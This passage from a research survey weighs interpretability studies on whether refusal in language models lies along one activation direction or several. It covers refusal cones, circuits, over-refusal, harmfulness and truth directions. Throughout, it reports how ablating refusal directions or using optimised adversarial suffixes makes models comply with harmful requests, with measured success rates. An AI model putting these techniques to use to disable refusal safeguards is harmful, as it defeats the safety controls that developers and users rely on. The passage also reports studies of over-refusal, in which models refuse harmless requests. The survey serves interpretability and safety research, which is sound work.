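controls refusal. (These λs are unrelated to the loss weights.) This set is a concept cone. In one dimension it is a ray, in two a quarter of a plane, and in three the corner region between three perpendicular edges. Negative multiples are not allowed because reversing a direction that promotes refusal would work against it. The search applied the three losses both to the edges b₁, …, b_N and to random directions from inside the cone.

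To test a finished cone, they drew 256 directions from it and ablated each one. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, but as the dimension grew, the worst directions in the sample became much less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, performance dropped markedly beyond four dimensions. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the cones of smaller models deteriorated faster, possibly because their activations have fewer dimensions (1,536 in the 1.5B model against 5,120 in the 14B one).

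### How one mechanism could produce a whole cone

Every direction in a cone can control refusal by itself. This doesn't show that a model needs several dimensions for refusal, because all these directions could act on the same mechanism later in the model.

Suppose harmful requests have the activation (2, 2) and harmless ones (0, 0), and that later layers produce a refusal whenever the two entries add up to more than 3. Ablating (1, 0) turns (2, 2) into (0, 2), which lowers the sum from 4 to 2 and stops the refusal. Ablating (0, 1) also lowers the sum to 2, and ablating any direction in between lowers it further. Adding four units of any of these directions to (0, 0) gives a sum of at least 4, so the model refuses a harmless request. The whole quarter-plane between (1, 0) and (0, 1) is therefore a two-dimensional concept cone, even though refusal depends only on the sum of the two entries.

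The same example extends to more dimensions. If the sum has n equal entries, removing one takes away only 1/n of it. With five entries, 80% of the sum remains, which is above the three quarters needed for a refusal here, so ablating an edge of the cone no longer prevents refusal, while ablating a direction near its middle still does. In general, the squared cosines between n perpendicular directions and any single readout add up to at most 1, so at least one direction has a squared cosine of 1/n or smaller. If an activation lies along the readout, ablating that direction removes at most 1/n of the activation's component along the readout.

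So the weakening of the worst directions is what we would expect from a single readout. Wollschläger and colleagues also noticed that the edges of their cones tended to deteriorate first. But a model with a handful of separate mechanisms would also run out of effective perpendicular directions at some point, so this doesn't prove there is only one readout.

The researchers looked for signs that different directions do different things. For each harmful prompt, they sampled several directions from the four-dimensional cone in Gemma 2 2B and kept the most effective one. For comparison, they randomly sampled the same number of responses using a single direction and kept the best one. Sampling from the cone worked better with few tries, which suggests that some directions suit some prompts better than others. With many tries, random variation between responses mattered more.

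### Perpendicular directions can affect each other

If two directions r and v are perpendicular, ablating v does not change an activation's component along r:

r·(x − v(v·x)) = r·x, because r·v = 0.

But this only holds at the point of the intervention. The next layer computes a non-linear function of the entire activation, including its component along v, and adds the result to the residual stream, which may change the component along r. Suppose a later layer takes the component along v, if it is positive, and adds the same amount along r. An activation with a component of 2 along v and 1 along r then ends up with 3 along r. Ablating v first would leave the component along r at 1.

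Wollschläger and colleagues trained a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the difference in means, then ablated each of the two while the model processed 128 harmful instructions. Ablating either direction made the other less prominent in later layers. Two perpendicular refusal directions could therefore be successive stages of one process.

This led them to a stricter criterion. Two directions are representationally independent over a set of layers if ablating either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every one of those layers. Real directions can only meet this condition approximately, so the researchers added a fourth loss to their search that penalises squared changes in cosine similarity. They found a direction nearly independent of the difference in means, then another nearly independent of both, and so on. Each suppressed refusal better than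 a random direction, but the later ones were weaker.

Wollschläger and colleagues also ablated several of these directions together in Gemma 2 2B. Each additional direction suppressed refusal further, though the gains became smaller after four. Ablating four or more suppressed refusal better than ablating the difference in means. Ablating several difference-in-means directions from different layers did not bring this improvement. They conclude that refusal involves several distinct mechanisms.

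One experiment tested whether text can affect the directions that the optimiser found, using suffixes optimised to reduce the component along the first independent direction. The suffixes got past refusal 36% of the time, about as often as ablating the direction did. Text can therefore affect the direction, but these suffixes were very unusual, and the experiment doesn't show whether ordinary requests affect it separately from the main one.

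The independence experiment is good evidence against one version of the single-mechanism objection. If ablating one direction leaves another intact throughout the network, the two are not successive stages of one process. But the criterion covers only the components along the two directions, not what later layers compute from them, so both could still feed a single readout. In the example with (2, 2), ablating the first entry leaves the second at 2, and ablating both reduces the sum further than ablating one. Both of the experiment's main findings, independence and additive effects, therefore also occur in a system with only one readout. With just two entries, ablating one would still change the cosine because it shortens the activation, but with thousands of entries this change would be small.

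Another problem is that the search used the same example responses as targets for every direction, and these came from ablating or adding the difference in means. A search for vectors that reproduce one direction's effects is poorly suited to finding mechanisms with different effects. Wollschläger and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that more varied responses might reveal further independent mechanisms. It also took four independent directions to do better than the difference in means, so that single direction already provided most of the control that the four did.

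### Different vectors, the same route

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) tested more directly whether different refusal vectors work through the same mechanism. They obtained three vectors for each of two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. They computed the first as a difference in means, trained the second to make the desired responses more likely, and trained the third to favour responses with the desired behaviour over responses without it. All three acted at the same layer, but the cosine similarities between them were only 0.10 to 0.42.

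The researchers treated each model as a network of connections between its components and estimated how much each connection contributed to the steering effect. A set of connections that together carry the effect is called a circuit. To test a circuit C, they steered the model while holding every connection outside C at its unsteered value, and calculated the share of the effect that survived:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

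Here m is the model's score for the next word of the steered response minus its score for the next word of the unsteered one. M is the whole model, and ∅ is the unsteered model. About 10% of the connections were enough to reach 85% faithfulness.

The circuits for the three vectors were nearly the same. Cheng and colleagues found that about 90% or more of a smaller circuit for one vector was also in a larger circuit for another. Overlapping circuits can still work differently, so they also steered with one vector while leaving only another vector's circuit active. Most of the steering effect remained, compared with less than 10% when they left only a random circuit of twice the size active.

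Attention heads determine both which earlier tokens to draw on and what information to copy from them. In the same study, freezing the choice of tokens reduced steering performance by only 8.83% across three model families, so the steering vectors mostly change what the heads copy. The adversarial suffix studied by Arditi and colleagues instead changed which tokens the heads drew on. The two interventions may act at different points of the same path.

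Cheng and colleagues' results are good evidence that vectors with low cosine similarity can share a mechanism. Some of the results come from the same small Gemma model in which Wollschläger and colleagues removed several independent directions, but they don't refute Wollschläger and colleagues' conclusion. The Gemma circuit contained about 900 of 8,790 connections, so it could contain more than one mechanism. The three vectors also had positive cosine similarities with one another, and Cheng and colleagues had not selected them for independence. A better test would be to trace circuits for the representationally independent directions and check whether those circuits overlap too.

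Other results from 2026 fit a shared mechanism. Wang and colleagues found that one direction is enough to control safety refusals. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) reports that different categories of refusal have distinct directions, but that adding any of them leads to a similar trade-off with over-refusal.

### Several inputs to one refusal direction

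A model may also represent several reasons for refusal separately before combining them. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) found signs of this when they fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to refuse jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request, for instance as role-play. They fitted a linear map from the model's activations before fine-tuning to those afterwards, then extracted the main perpendicular directions of the change.

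In later layers, the largest direction accurately predicted whether the model would refuse, and ablating it removed the fine-tuned model's ability to refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks. One responded to words that set up a fictional or hypothetical scenario, and another to mentions of ChatGPT, which are common in role-play prompts. Ablating one of the smaller directions stopped the model from refusing one type of jailbreak but left its other refusals in place.

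Pan and colleagues then estimated how much the directions at layer 14 contributed to the main refusal direction at layer 25. The main direction at layer 14, which responded to harmful subject matter, scored 0.52. The role-play direction scored 0.09, and the direction for hypothetical scenarios scored −0.11, meaning that it made refusal less likely. In this model, intervening on a small early direction is enough to prevent one kind of refusal, while all kinds can be prevented at a later layer, where the inputs have been combined.

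These directions describe only what fine-tuning changed. The model could already refuse plainly harmful requests before fine-tuning, and anything it had learned by then that fine-tuning didn't change would not show up. The smaller directions also depend on which jailbreaks the researchers included in the training data.

### Models in which one direction is not enough

The strongest evidence that controlling refusal can require several directions comes from newer models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) studies four sizes of Qwen 3, a family of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The method trains a non-linear classifier to distinguish harmful from harmless requests, then takes the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest.

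Ablating one direction made the 1.7B model comply with 73% of harmful requests and the 4B model with 52%. In the 8B model, it was only 20%. Ablating three directions raised this to 62%, and five to 73%. Random directions had no effect on the 8B and 14B models, even when Winninger ablated ten of them, so the improvement was not just the result of general damage. (In the 1.7B model, random directions did increase compliance, from 22% to 45%.)

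Three other methods, including the difference in means and the cone search of Wollschläger and colleagues, achieved at most 23% with a single direction in the 8B model. This makes it less likely that the weak one-direction result came from a method missing the best direction. In the 14B model, even five of Winninger's directions achieved only 19%. Either refusal in the 14B model needs more than five dimensions, or all the methods are missing something important.

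The additional directions also behaved differently from the first. When Winninger added each direction to the 8B model's activations on harmless requests, the first induced refusals. The second did so for some requests but soon produced nonsense, the third and fourth had hardly any effect, and the fifth had none. Ablating the later directions without the first was also much less effective at suppressing refusal. If a refusal direction must induce refusal when added and suppress it when ablated, only the first clearly qualifies. Winninger does not know whether this asymmetry is real or due to an implementation error.

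Model size alone cannot explain why one direction failed, since Arditi and colleagues had succeeded with models of 70 and 72 billion parameters. The chain of thought may be part of the reason. Winninger took every direction from the last token of the request, before the reasoning began, so the directions may not describe later activations, when the model is thinking about whether to answer. Measurement is also a problem, because Winninger used other language models to judge the responses and notes that their scores can change with their instructions.

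### Why refusal might be concentrated at all

Harmful requests can be about almost anything, so it is surprising that one direction controls refusal across all of them. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, looks for the reason in the wording of the refusals models are trained on. Refusals tend to start in the same few ways. In the models Arditi and colleagues studied, one or two tokens in each model family typically marked the start of a refusal, as in "I cannot", "I'm sorry" or "As an AI".

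Training on such refusals tends to push activations in one direction. At its final layer, a model scores every possible next token k by multiplying the activation h with an output vector w_k for that token. If the training example is a refusal that begins with token r, the loss for that token is −log p(r), and its gradient with respect to h is

g = −w_r + Σ_k p_k w_k,

where p_k is the probability that the model currently gives to token k. Lowering the loss means moving h against this gradient, towards w_r and away from the average of the output vectors that the model's own predictions favour. If every refusal starts with "I", then w_r is the same in every example, and the pushes are nearly parallel unless the predictions differ a great deal. If refusals start in many ways, the pushes spread out.

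Labunets measures this spread by the stable rank of a matrix, which is the sum of its squared entries divided by the square of its largest singular value. If each row represents one example, the stable rank is 1 when all rows are parallel and k when rows of equal length are split evenly among k perpendicular directions. For the opening tokens, it is 1 divided by the share of refusals that start with the most common token. Eighty refusals therefore have a stable rank of 1 if they all start with the same token and 16 if they are spread evenly over 16 opening tokens. The stable rank measures how activations vary, so it does not count the directions needed for control.

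Labunets tested the idea on OLMo-2 1B, whose developers have published versions from several stages of training. The version that had only learned to continue text rarely refused, and removing its difference-in-means direction had almost no effect. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses, the model refused nearly all the harmful test prompts and had a working refusal direction. Later training left that direction largely the same, but removing it had a bigger effect.

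To connect the refusal direction to training, Labunets took one tiny training step on each of 60 harmful prompts and recorded how the activations moved. In a middle layer, steps towards a refusal moved them along the refusal direction on average, while steps towards a compliant answer or random English words moved them the opposite way. The changes from refusal training had a stable rank of about 1 to 3, as did the displacements of harmful prompts from the harmless average. The strongest axis of the training changes only partly matched the refusal direction, with an average absolute cosine similarity of 0.56.

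The most informative experiment varied how the refusals began while keeping the requests the same. Labunets took 40 chemistry questions and trained separate copies of the model to refuse them, with 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different first tokens across each copy's training refusals. Because the copies learned at different speeds, Labunets compared them at the point where each first refused at least 60% of the questions. More varied openings produced a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction then had less effect on refusals. An analysis of the original model had shown a similar pattern among 80-prompt sets with different numbers of openings, but the sets also contained different requests, which could have caused it.

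Pan and colleagues had seen something compatible with this in Llama. After supervised fine-tuning on refusals, one direction accounted for most of the change at the final layer, but after training on preferences between pairs of responses, the number of directions needed kept rising towards the end of the network. They guessed that this was because preference training leads to more diverse responses.

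Labunets's experiments cover one small model and a few dozen prompts at a time, and the calculations use only the first token of each refusal. Labunets also tested the directions on the same prompts used to find them. Because Labunets never removed more than one direction, the experiments don't show whether varied openings make refusal more robust or only mean that someone must remove a few more directions. The theory might explain why Winninger needed several directions for Qwen 3 8B, if that model was trained on more varied refusals than the older models, but neither Labunets nor Winninger compared the models' training data.

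## Refusing for other reasons, and judging a request harmful

The experiments on refusal so far mostly used harmful requests. But chat models also refuse requests they can't fulfill and questions too vague to answer. They refuse some harmless requests that look dangerous, which researchers call over-refusal, and they may refuse anything if instructed to. The number of dimensions a study finds may therefore depend on which of these refusals it includes.

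### Eleven sets of requests

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) compared 11 sets of requests that a model should not simply carry out. Six concerned safety or content policy, such as hate speech, help with crimes, and professional advice that a model isn't qualified to give. Two sets went beyond what the model can do or treated it as a person, and two were incomplete or had no definite answer. The last set is labelled "over-refusal", but according to the paper's appendix the requests on its refusal side are unsafe, so it is a doubtful measure of over-refusal.

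For each set, the researchers calculated a direction as the difference between the mean activations for 32 of its requests and for 32 harmless ones, using activations from just before the response. In Gemma 2 9B, pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6. The highest value was 0.92, between hate speech and help with crimes, and the lowest was −0.06, between incomplete requests and the over-refusal set. The directions fell into two groups, one for safety and content policy and one for missing abilities and unclear requests.

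Noise explains little of this. When Joad and colleagues drew repeated samples from the same category, the resulting directions had an average cosine similarity of about 0.96 or more. But the directions may reflect the requests rather than the refusals, since an incomplete question differs from an ordinary one whether or not the model declines it.

The researchers checked whether subject matter could explain the differences. Every set covered many topics, and they also rewrote requests to keep the topic but invite another kind of refusal. In one case, they rewrote safety requests to ask for things the model cannot do, and calculated a new direction from them. Steering with that direction made Gemma cite its own limitations in 26 of 50 responses to harmful requests, up from 6 without steering. Three other rewritings had smaller effects, and two had none. The directions therefore seem to depend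 at least partly on the reason for refusing. It is still unclear whether the model has a separate process for deciding to refuse for each reason, or one process that they all share.

### Adding a direction is an easier test than removing it

Joad and colleagues added each of the 11 directions to the models' activations on 200 prompts, half of them harmful. At the strength used for their main results, Gemma refused at least 92% of the harmful prompts and 93% of the harmless ones, whichever direction they added. Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B behaved similarly, except that the direction for incomplete requests had a weaker effect in Llama and almost none in Qwen. They describe the directions as a shared "one-dimensional control knob". This fits Cheng and colleagues' finding that different safety vectors act through nearly the same circuit.

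Differences between directions are hard to see, however, when the model refuses almost everything. At a lower strength, all 11 directions brought Gemma's refusals of harmful prompts to between 91% and 99%, but over-refusal ranged from 38% to 82%. Some of this spread arises because certain directions need a larger multiple to have the same effect. That doesn't explain all of it, because the trade-offs between refusing harmful prompts and over-refusing are similar but not identical. Two directions that both produced 98–99% refusal of harmful prompts had over-refusal rates of 56% and 82%.

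The directions also changed the reasons Gemma gave for refusing. With the direction for unsupported requests, every refusal cited the model's limitations. When asked how to steal money from an old lady, for example, it replied that it had no body. Most safety directions led it to call requests illegal or harmful. This pattern was less clear in Llama and Qwen, where the direction for requests that treat the model as a person mostly produced safety refusals.

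Joad and colleagues removed a single safety direction from the models and tested them on 47 prompts per category, all of which Gemma normally refused. Gemma then refused only 0–15% of the prompts in the safety and policy categories, but still refused 34–45% of those about missing abilities or unclear requests. Llama and Qwen still refused 11–49% of the prompts in this second group, with most categories around 30–50%. The researchers conclude that these refusals rely on additional components. Even so, removing the safety direction stopped more than half of Gemma's refusals in this group. The reduction for Llama and Qwen can't be calculated from these figures, because the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's behaviour.

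In another test, which pooled prompts from all the categories, ablating any one of the 11 directions stopped at most 14% of Gemma's refusals. Yet adding any of the same directions had made it refuse nearly everything. A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose later layers refuse whenever an activation's component along a direction w is high enough, and let r be another direction whose cosine similarity with w is c. Adding α times r changes the component along w to

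w·(x + αr) = w·x + αc.

If the activation on a refused prompt lies along w, so that x = aw, ablating r leaves

w·(x − r(r·x)) = a(1 − c²).

With c = 0.5, adding r at twice the strength works as well as adding w, but ablating r leaves 75% of the component that triggers refusal. So directions can have similar effects when added even if they overlap only partly with what later layers use. For the same reason, a failed ablation doesn't show that the model has a separate mechanism for each kind of refusal.

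This model does not explain all the ablation results. A direction from the ordinary safety set stopped 2% of Gemma's refusals in the pooled test, while one from a filtered selection of the same dataset stopped 76%. The evidence for a shared component is also weaker than the main results of Joad and colleagues suggest. They write that a direction from a mixture of all 11 sets stopped 70–87% of refusals in the three models, but plain mixtures of the 11 sets stopped 35–46% on average. The higher figures match the best of several recipes in the appendix, and the matching recipe for Qwen used prompts from only one safety dataset.

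Joad and colleagues also looked for shared components with sparse autoencoders. They ranked features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on answered ones, and compared the top 1,000 for each category at three layers of Gemma. Any two categories shared between 731 and 977 of these features. (The paper also reports that all 11 categories share 882 features at the last of these layers, which is impossible if one pair shares only 731.) Some features appeared in only one or a few categories, such as a feature for requests to transcribe or translate audio.

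The researchers interpret this as a common core with category-specific additions. But the average of just ten features was enough to steer the model, so the overlap in a list of 1,000 may include many that matter little for refusal. It is also unclear what the shared features represent. When a language model labelled one of them using the examples that activated it most, it gave the label as harmful public messages in one dataset and unsupported media in another.

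### Refusing because the instructions say so

Wang and colleagues separated two kinds of refusal more sharply. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of any request when the prompt instructs the model to refuse everything. Their measure of control is the share of responses that are coherent and also show the intended behaviour. For added directions the intended behaviour is refusing, and for ablated ones it is not refusing. If S(k) is this share with k directions, a behaviour has steering dimensionality t when both kinds of intervention satisfy

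S(k + 1) ≥ S(k) for k < t, and S(k) ≈ S(t) for k ≥ t.

Control also has to be reliable at t, because a method that never works levels off immediately.

They took directions from two contrast sets of 200 pairs each. The first paired harmful requests with harmless ones, as in most earlier studies. For the second, a model wrote both a refusal and a helpful answer to the same harmless question, and the researchers compared activations at the last token of each response. They then extracted subspaces of one, two, three and five dimensions from the differences within pairs, using three methods:

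- K-means sorts the differences into k clusters and takes the centre of each. With one cluster, this is the difference in means.
- Singular value decomposition finds the perpendicular directions along which the differences are largest.
- Principal component analysis does the same after subtracting the average difference.

Wang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B. They added directions on 50 harmless requests and ablated them in four settings with 50 requests each: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful ones, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless requests with an instruction to refuse everything.

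With the first contrast set, one direction was enough in both models, and adding more made them refuse harmless requests only slightly more often. Ablating one direction suppressed refusals of harmful requests, with or without the instruction to refuse them. All three methods worked in Qwen, but principal component analysis did not work in Llama, probably because it first subtracts the average difference, which is the usual refusal direction.

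Ablating these safety directions did little to stop the models from refusing when instructed in the prompt to refuse everything. This is direct evidence that instructed refusal does not depend on the safety direction, at least in these two models. Similarly, Llama-2 7B kept refusing most harmful requests even with its refusal direction ablated, when the prompt included the developer's standard instructions.

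The second contrast set was meant to capture refusal in general, but even five directions from it did not reliably control refusals. In Llama with K-means, adding directions stopped helping after three, and ablating them had little effect in any of Llama's four settings. In Qwen, ablation changed whether the model refused but also made many responses incoherent. Wang and colleagues infer that refusal in general contexts has a much richer geometry than safety refusal.

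A simpler explanation for the Llama result is that the second contrast set may have missed a direction for instructed refusal. It missed a known direction in one of the four settings, which contained only harmful requests. A single direction from the first set had worked there, but directions from the second set failed. The most obvious reason is that the researchers read the activations at the last token of the response. By then the model has already written its refusal or its answer, so the difference in activations may reflect the wording of the finished text rather than the decision to refuse, which came many tokens earlier.

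Qwen's result is hard to interpret because the score counts only coherent responses. A subspace that stops refusals but garbles the answers scores low, however many dimensions refusal occupies. Ablating three or five of the safety directions also began to harm Qwen's coherence, so the damage isn't limited to the second contrast set. Wang and colleagues suggest that their subspace may overlap with directions the model needs for other things.

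Although one successful direction proves that one is enough, the failure of several five-dimensional subspaces does not prove that more than five dimensions are necessary. A fairer test would compare activations just before the response, on the same harmless requests with and without the instruction to refuse. It could also use gradient descent to search for directions that stop instructed refusals, as researchers did for the refusal cones. Instructed refusal might still need many directions, or it might have none of its own, because a model may follow an instruction to refuse using the same mechanism it uses to follow other instructions, such as one to answer in French.

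### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal, in which a model mistakes a harmless request for a harmful one and refuses it, might use the ordinary refusal direction. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) argue in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* that it does so only in part. They gave Llama 3.1 8B harmless tasks with alarming content, such as analysing the sentiment of "How to kill a person?". In their main dataset, the model wrongly refused 48 such requests, all of them for sentiment analysis or translation.

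In the middle layers, activations clustered by task. Requests the model wrongly refused lay close to requests it answered for the same task, and away from the harmful requests it refused. Maskey and colleagues then counted how many principal components were needed to explain 80% of the variance in each group. Throughout the middle layers, the wrongly refused requests needed substantially more components than the harmful ones, so they conclude that over-refusal spans a higher-dimensional subspace.

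But a count based on variance may not match the number of directions that control the refusals. Suppose activations on over-refused requests have a variance of 10 along each of four directions that reflect the task and content, and a variance of 1 along a fifth direction that alone triggers refusals. Three components explain 73% of the total variance of 41, and four explain 98%, so the 80% rule gives four dimensions, which exclude the one direction that controls the behaviour.

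In a later analysis in the same paper, Maskey and colleagues calculated a separate refusal direction for each task and measured how much of each set of directions the best single direction could capture.

| Model | Over-refusal | Harmful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

Only Llama shows a large gap. The researchers accept that the result is much weaker in the other two models.

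Maskey and colleagues also ablated the direction for harmful refusal in Llama, which reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20% and over-refusals from 55% to 25%. The ablation removed 69% of the correct refusals and 55% of the mistaken ones. Steering differently for each task eliminated the over-refusals, and the model still refused 30% of the harmful requests. This is good evidence that the harmful-refusal direction works poorly for fixing over-refusal. It doesn't show that over-refusal needs several directions, because the paper did not test whether the best single direction for over-refusal could control it.

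The measured angles between the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions also vary too much to show whether the two are the same. In Llama, the average over-refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.41 with the harmful-refusal direction at layer 17. On a larger set of tasks it was 0.67, and in Gemma 3 it was 0.90. Joad and colleagues compared harmless requests that Gemma 2 refused with harmless ones it answered, and found that the resulting direction had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1 with the harmful-refusal direction. This range suggests that the overlap depends heavily on the model, the layer and the choice of requests.

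### Believing a request harmful without declining it

Over-refusal also shows that harmfulness and refusal are different labels. Most studies build their refusal direction from harmful requests that the model refuses and harmless ones that it answers, so the two labels always agree and the direction could represent either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the labels by adding harmful requests that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses.

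Zhao and colleagues read activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the whole prompt. The latter is one of the formatting tokens from which Arditi and colleagues had taken their refusal direction. Zhao and colleagues had noticed that models refuse harmful requests much less often without these tokens, which suggested that something important happens there.

At the last token of the request, activations clustered by whether the request was harmful. Harmful requests that the model went on to accept lay closer to other harmful requests than to harmless ones. At the end of the prompt, activations clustered by whether the model was about to refuse, and these accepted requests lay closer to harmless requests that it answered. Harmless requests that the model refused shifted in the opposite direction, towards harmful requests that it refused. When Zhao and colleagues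 write that a model believes a request to be harmful, they mean that its activation at the last token of the request falls on the harmful side.

Zhao and colleagues calculated a harmfulness direction at the first place and a refusal direction at the second. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1. Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so the researchers needed another way to distinguish them. They devised a test in which the two directions should have opposite effects. They told the model that a user wanted to do something, asked whether this could cause harm, and instructed it to answer "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise.

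When the user wanted to make a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction left it at "No". When the user wanted to make a bomb, the model answered "Certainly". Either subtracting the harmfulness direction or adding the refusal direction changed this to "No".

We can learn little about the refusal direction from the cake example, because the answer was already "No", which is also a word that direction might promote. The bomb example is more informative, because adding the refusal direction should have reinforced "Certainly" if that direction stood for harm. It produced "No" instead, so its effect differs from that of the harmfulness direction. But a reader pointed out in an online discussion that saying "No" to a question isn't the same as declining to answer it. Zhao and colleagues replied that their name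 for the direction is mainly functional, and that the direction may simply make refusal words more likely.

A single score can separate harmful requests that the model refuses from harmless requests that it accepts. If the model also accepts some harmful requests and refuses some harmless ones, harmfulness and refusal rank the requests differently, so reading both takes two scores. Controlling refusal may still take only one direction, if the judgement of harm feeds into the decision to refuse and later layers depend only on that decision.

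The separation also changes with depth. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) calculated the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, using the same prompts and changing only the token. The two directions were most similar around layer 12 and almost perpendicular at layer 27. Researchers who looked only at layer 12 might conclude that harmfulness and refusal share one direction.

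Some of the difference between the two directions could come from reading them at different tokens. To test this, Chua and colleagues calculated a second pair of directions from the model's responses. At layer 27, the harmfulness directions from the prompt and the response were similar, as were the two refusal directions, but harmfulness and refusal remained nearly perpendicular. Token position alone would not produce this pattern. They found the same structure in five model families.

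*Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that the change in activations that accompanied a refusal was nearly orthogonal to the harmfulness direction at every layer of a multilingual model, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10 in magnitude. This is compatible with the mid-layer agreement in Llama, because this study compared refused with accepted requests, while Chua and colleagues compared harmful with harmless ones. The model detected harm about equally well across languages but refused more often in some than in others.

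Models may represent harmfulness along several directions. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied more between categories of risk than the refusal direction did. A post on Olmo 3 7B, *harmfulness directions in olmo*, reports that directions for different kinds of harm shared a structured space during training but never merged into one.

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, tested which of a model's judgements affect whether it refuses. The study built a three-dimensional subspace from moral and neutral texts, then copied parts of it between activations on matched requests in OLMo-3 7B. As the copied part grew from one dimension to three, the model's moral judgements changed more, but the effect on refusal levelled off at the effect of a single harm direction. About three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the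 moral subspace. Ablating the refusal direction reduced refusals from 25% to zero but barely changed the score for moral judgement, which fell from 0.75 to 0.73.

The copying experiment used only 42 pairs of requests in one model. In a similar check on Llama 3.1 8B, by contrast, refusal responded to broader moral content as well as to harm.

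## Telling true statements from false ones

A model can write a false statement even though its activations distinguish that statement from a true one. If a single direction in the activations carried this distinction, a developer could use it to check whether the model represents what it writes as true. In many models, researchers have found directions that separate true statements from false ones, but a probe trained on one kind of statement often fails on another. They disagree about whether this means that models have several separate representations of truth.

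### A truth direction in Llama 2

*The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) uses short statements that are indisputably true or false, about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, or which of two numbers is larger. The paper uses "truth" to mean only that a statement is factually correct, not that the model is being honest.

"The Geometry of Truth" tested where Llama 2 stores information about whether a statement is true. The prompt contained some statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, followed by an unlabelled one, "The city of Chicago is in Canada". The experiment replaced single activations with ones from the same prompt about Toronto, for which the statement is true. Replacing the activations at the statement's last word and full stop pushed the model towards TRUE, so the paper looked for truth directions there.

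In the 13B and 70B models, true and false statements separated clearly along the first two principal components. Probes also worked across topics, and those trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy.

A probe like this might only detect whether a text is likely, since true statements are often more probable than false ones. Among negated statements, the false ones are usually more probable. For example, after "The city of Paris is not in", Llama 2 70B gives France a higher probability than any other country, which makes the statement false. Marks and Tegmark therefore trained probes on likely and unlikely text that stated no facts. These probes did worse than chance at telling true statements from false ones in datasets where probable statements tend to be false, so the models must represent something about truth besides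 probability.

They also steered the model by adding their directions to the activations of false statements and subtracting them from those of true ones. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels false statements TRUE as confidently as it does true ones, or the reverse. In the 13B model, a difference in means from statements about cities and their negations scored 0.85 for turning false into true and 0.97 for turning true into false, even though the test statements were about Spanish words. A logistic probe trained on the same data scored only 0.33 and 0.52, although it classified the test statements about equally well. But the difference in means from likely and unlikely text also scored 0.70 and 0.54. Truth and probability are strongly correlated in the Spanish dataset, so some of the steering effect may come from making statements seem more or less plausible.

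In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose an explanation for why models would develop a truth direction without being trained to mark statements as true. They suggest that true statements tend to occur alongside other true statements in training text, and false ones alongside false ones, so a model that can tell which kind of text it is reading can predict the next words better. When they trained a one-layer transformer on artificial data with this pattern, it first memorised individual facts and only much later separated true from false statements linearly.

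### Four statements on a plane

Probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on statements that contain "not". Marks and Tegmark found a possible reason in the 13B model. In early layers, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for the negated statements. The two directions were roughly perpendicular in later layers and aligned in still later ones.

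*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) explains such failures with two directions. Along the general direction, true statements always score higher than false ones. Along the polarity direction, true statements score higher than false ones if they are affirmative and lower if they are negated. The table shows an invented example in which the polarity direction has twice the effect of the general one. The last column gives the score from a probe along (1, 2), the direction from the false affirmative statement to the true one.

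| Statement | General | Polarity | Score along (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France (true) | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan (false) | −1 | −2 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan (true) | 1 | −2 | −3 |
| Paris is not in France (false) | −1 | 2 | 3 |

The probe classifies both affirmative statements correctly and both negated ones incorrectly. If the polarity coordinates were ±b instead of ±2, the same method would give a probe along (1, b), which would score the true negated statement 1 − b². The probe therefore classifies negated statements correctly when b is below 1, can't tell true ones from false ones when b is 1, and gets them backwards when b is above 1. The cosine similarity between the affirmative and negated truth directions is (1 − b²)/(1 + b²), which is positive, zero or negative in the same three cases. If b shrank across layers, it would produce the sequence that Marks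 and Tegmark saw.

Researchers can recover the two directions from data by calculating one difference in means for affirmative statements, t_A, and another for negated statements, t_N. Adding them gives the general direction, because the polarity components cancel, and the difference t_A − t_N gives the polarity direction. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) used these formulas on a small model, Qwen 2.5 1.5B. The affirmative direction had an AUROC of 0.981 on affirmative statements but 0.079 on negated ones, so it usually scored false negated statements higher than true ones. The general direction reached 0.954 on the negated statements.

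Bürger and colleagues found the plane in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. A detector based on it classified simple statements as true or false with 94% accuracy, according to the final version of *Truth is Universal*.

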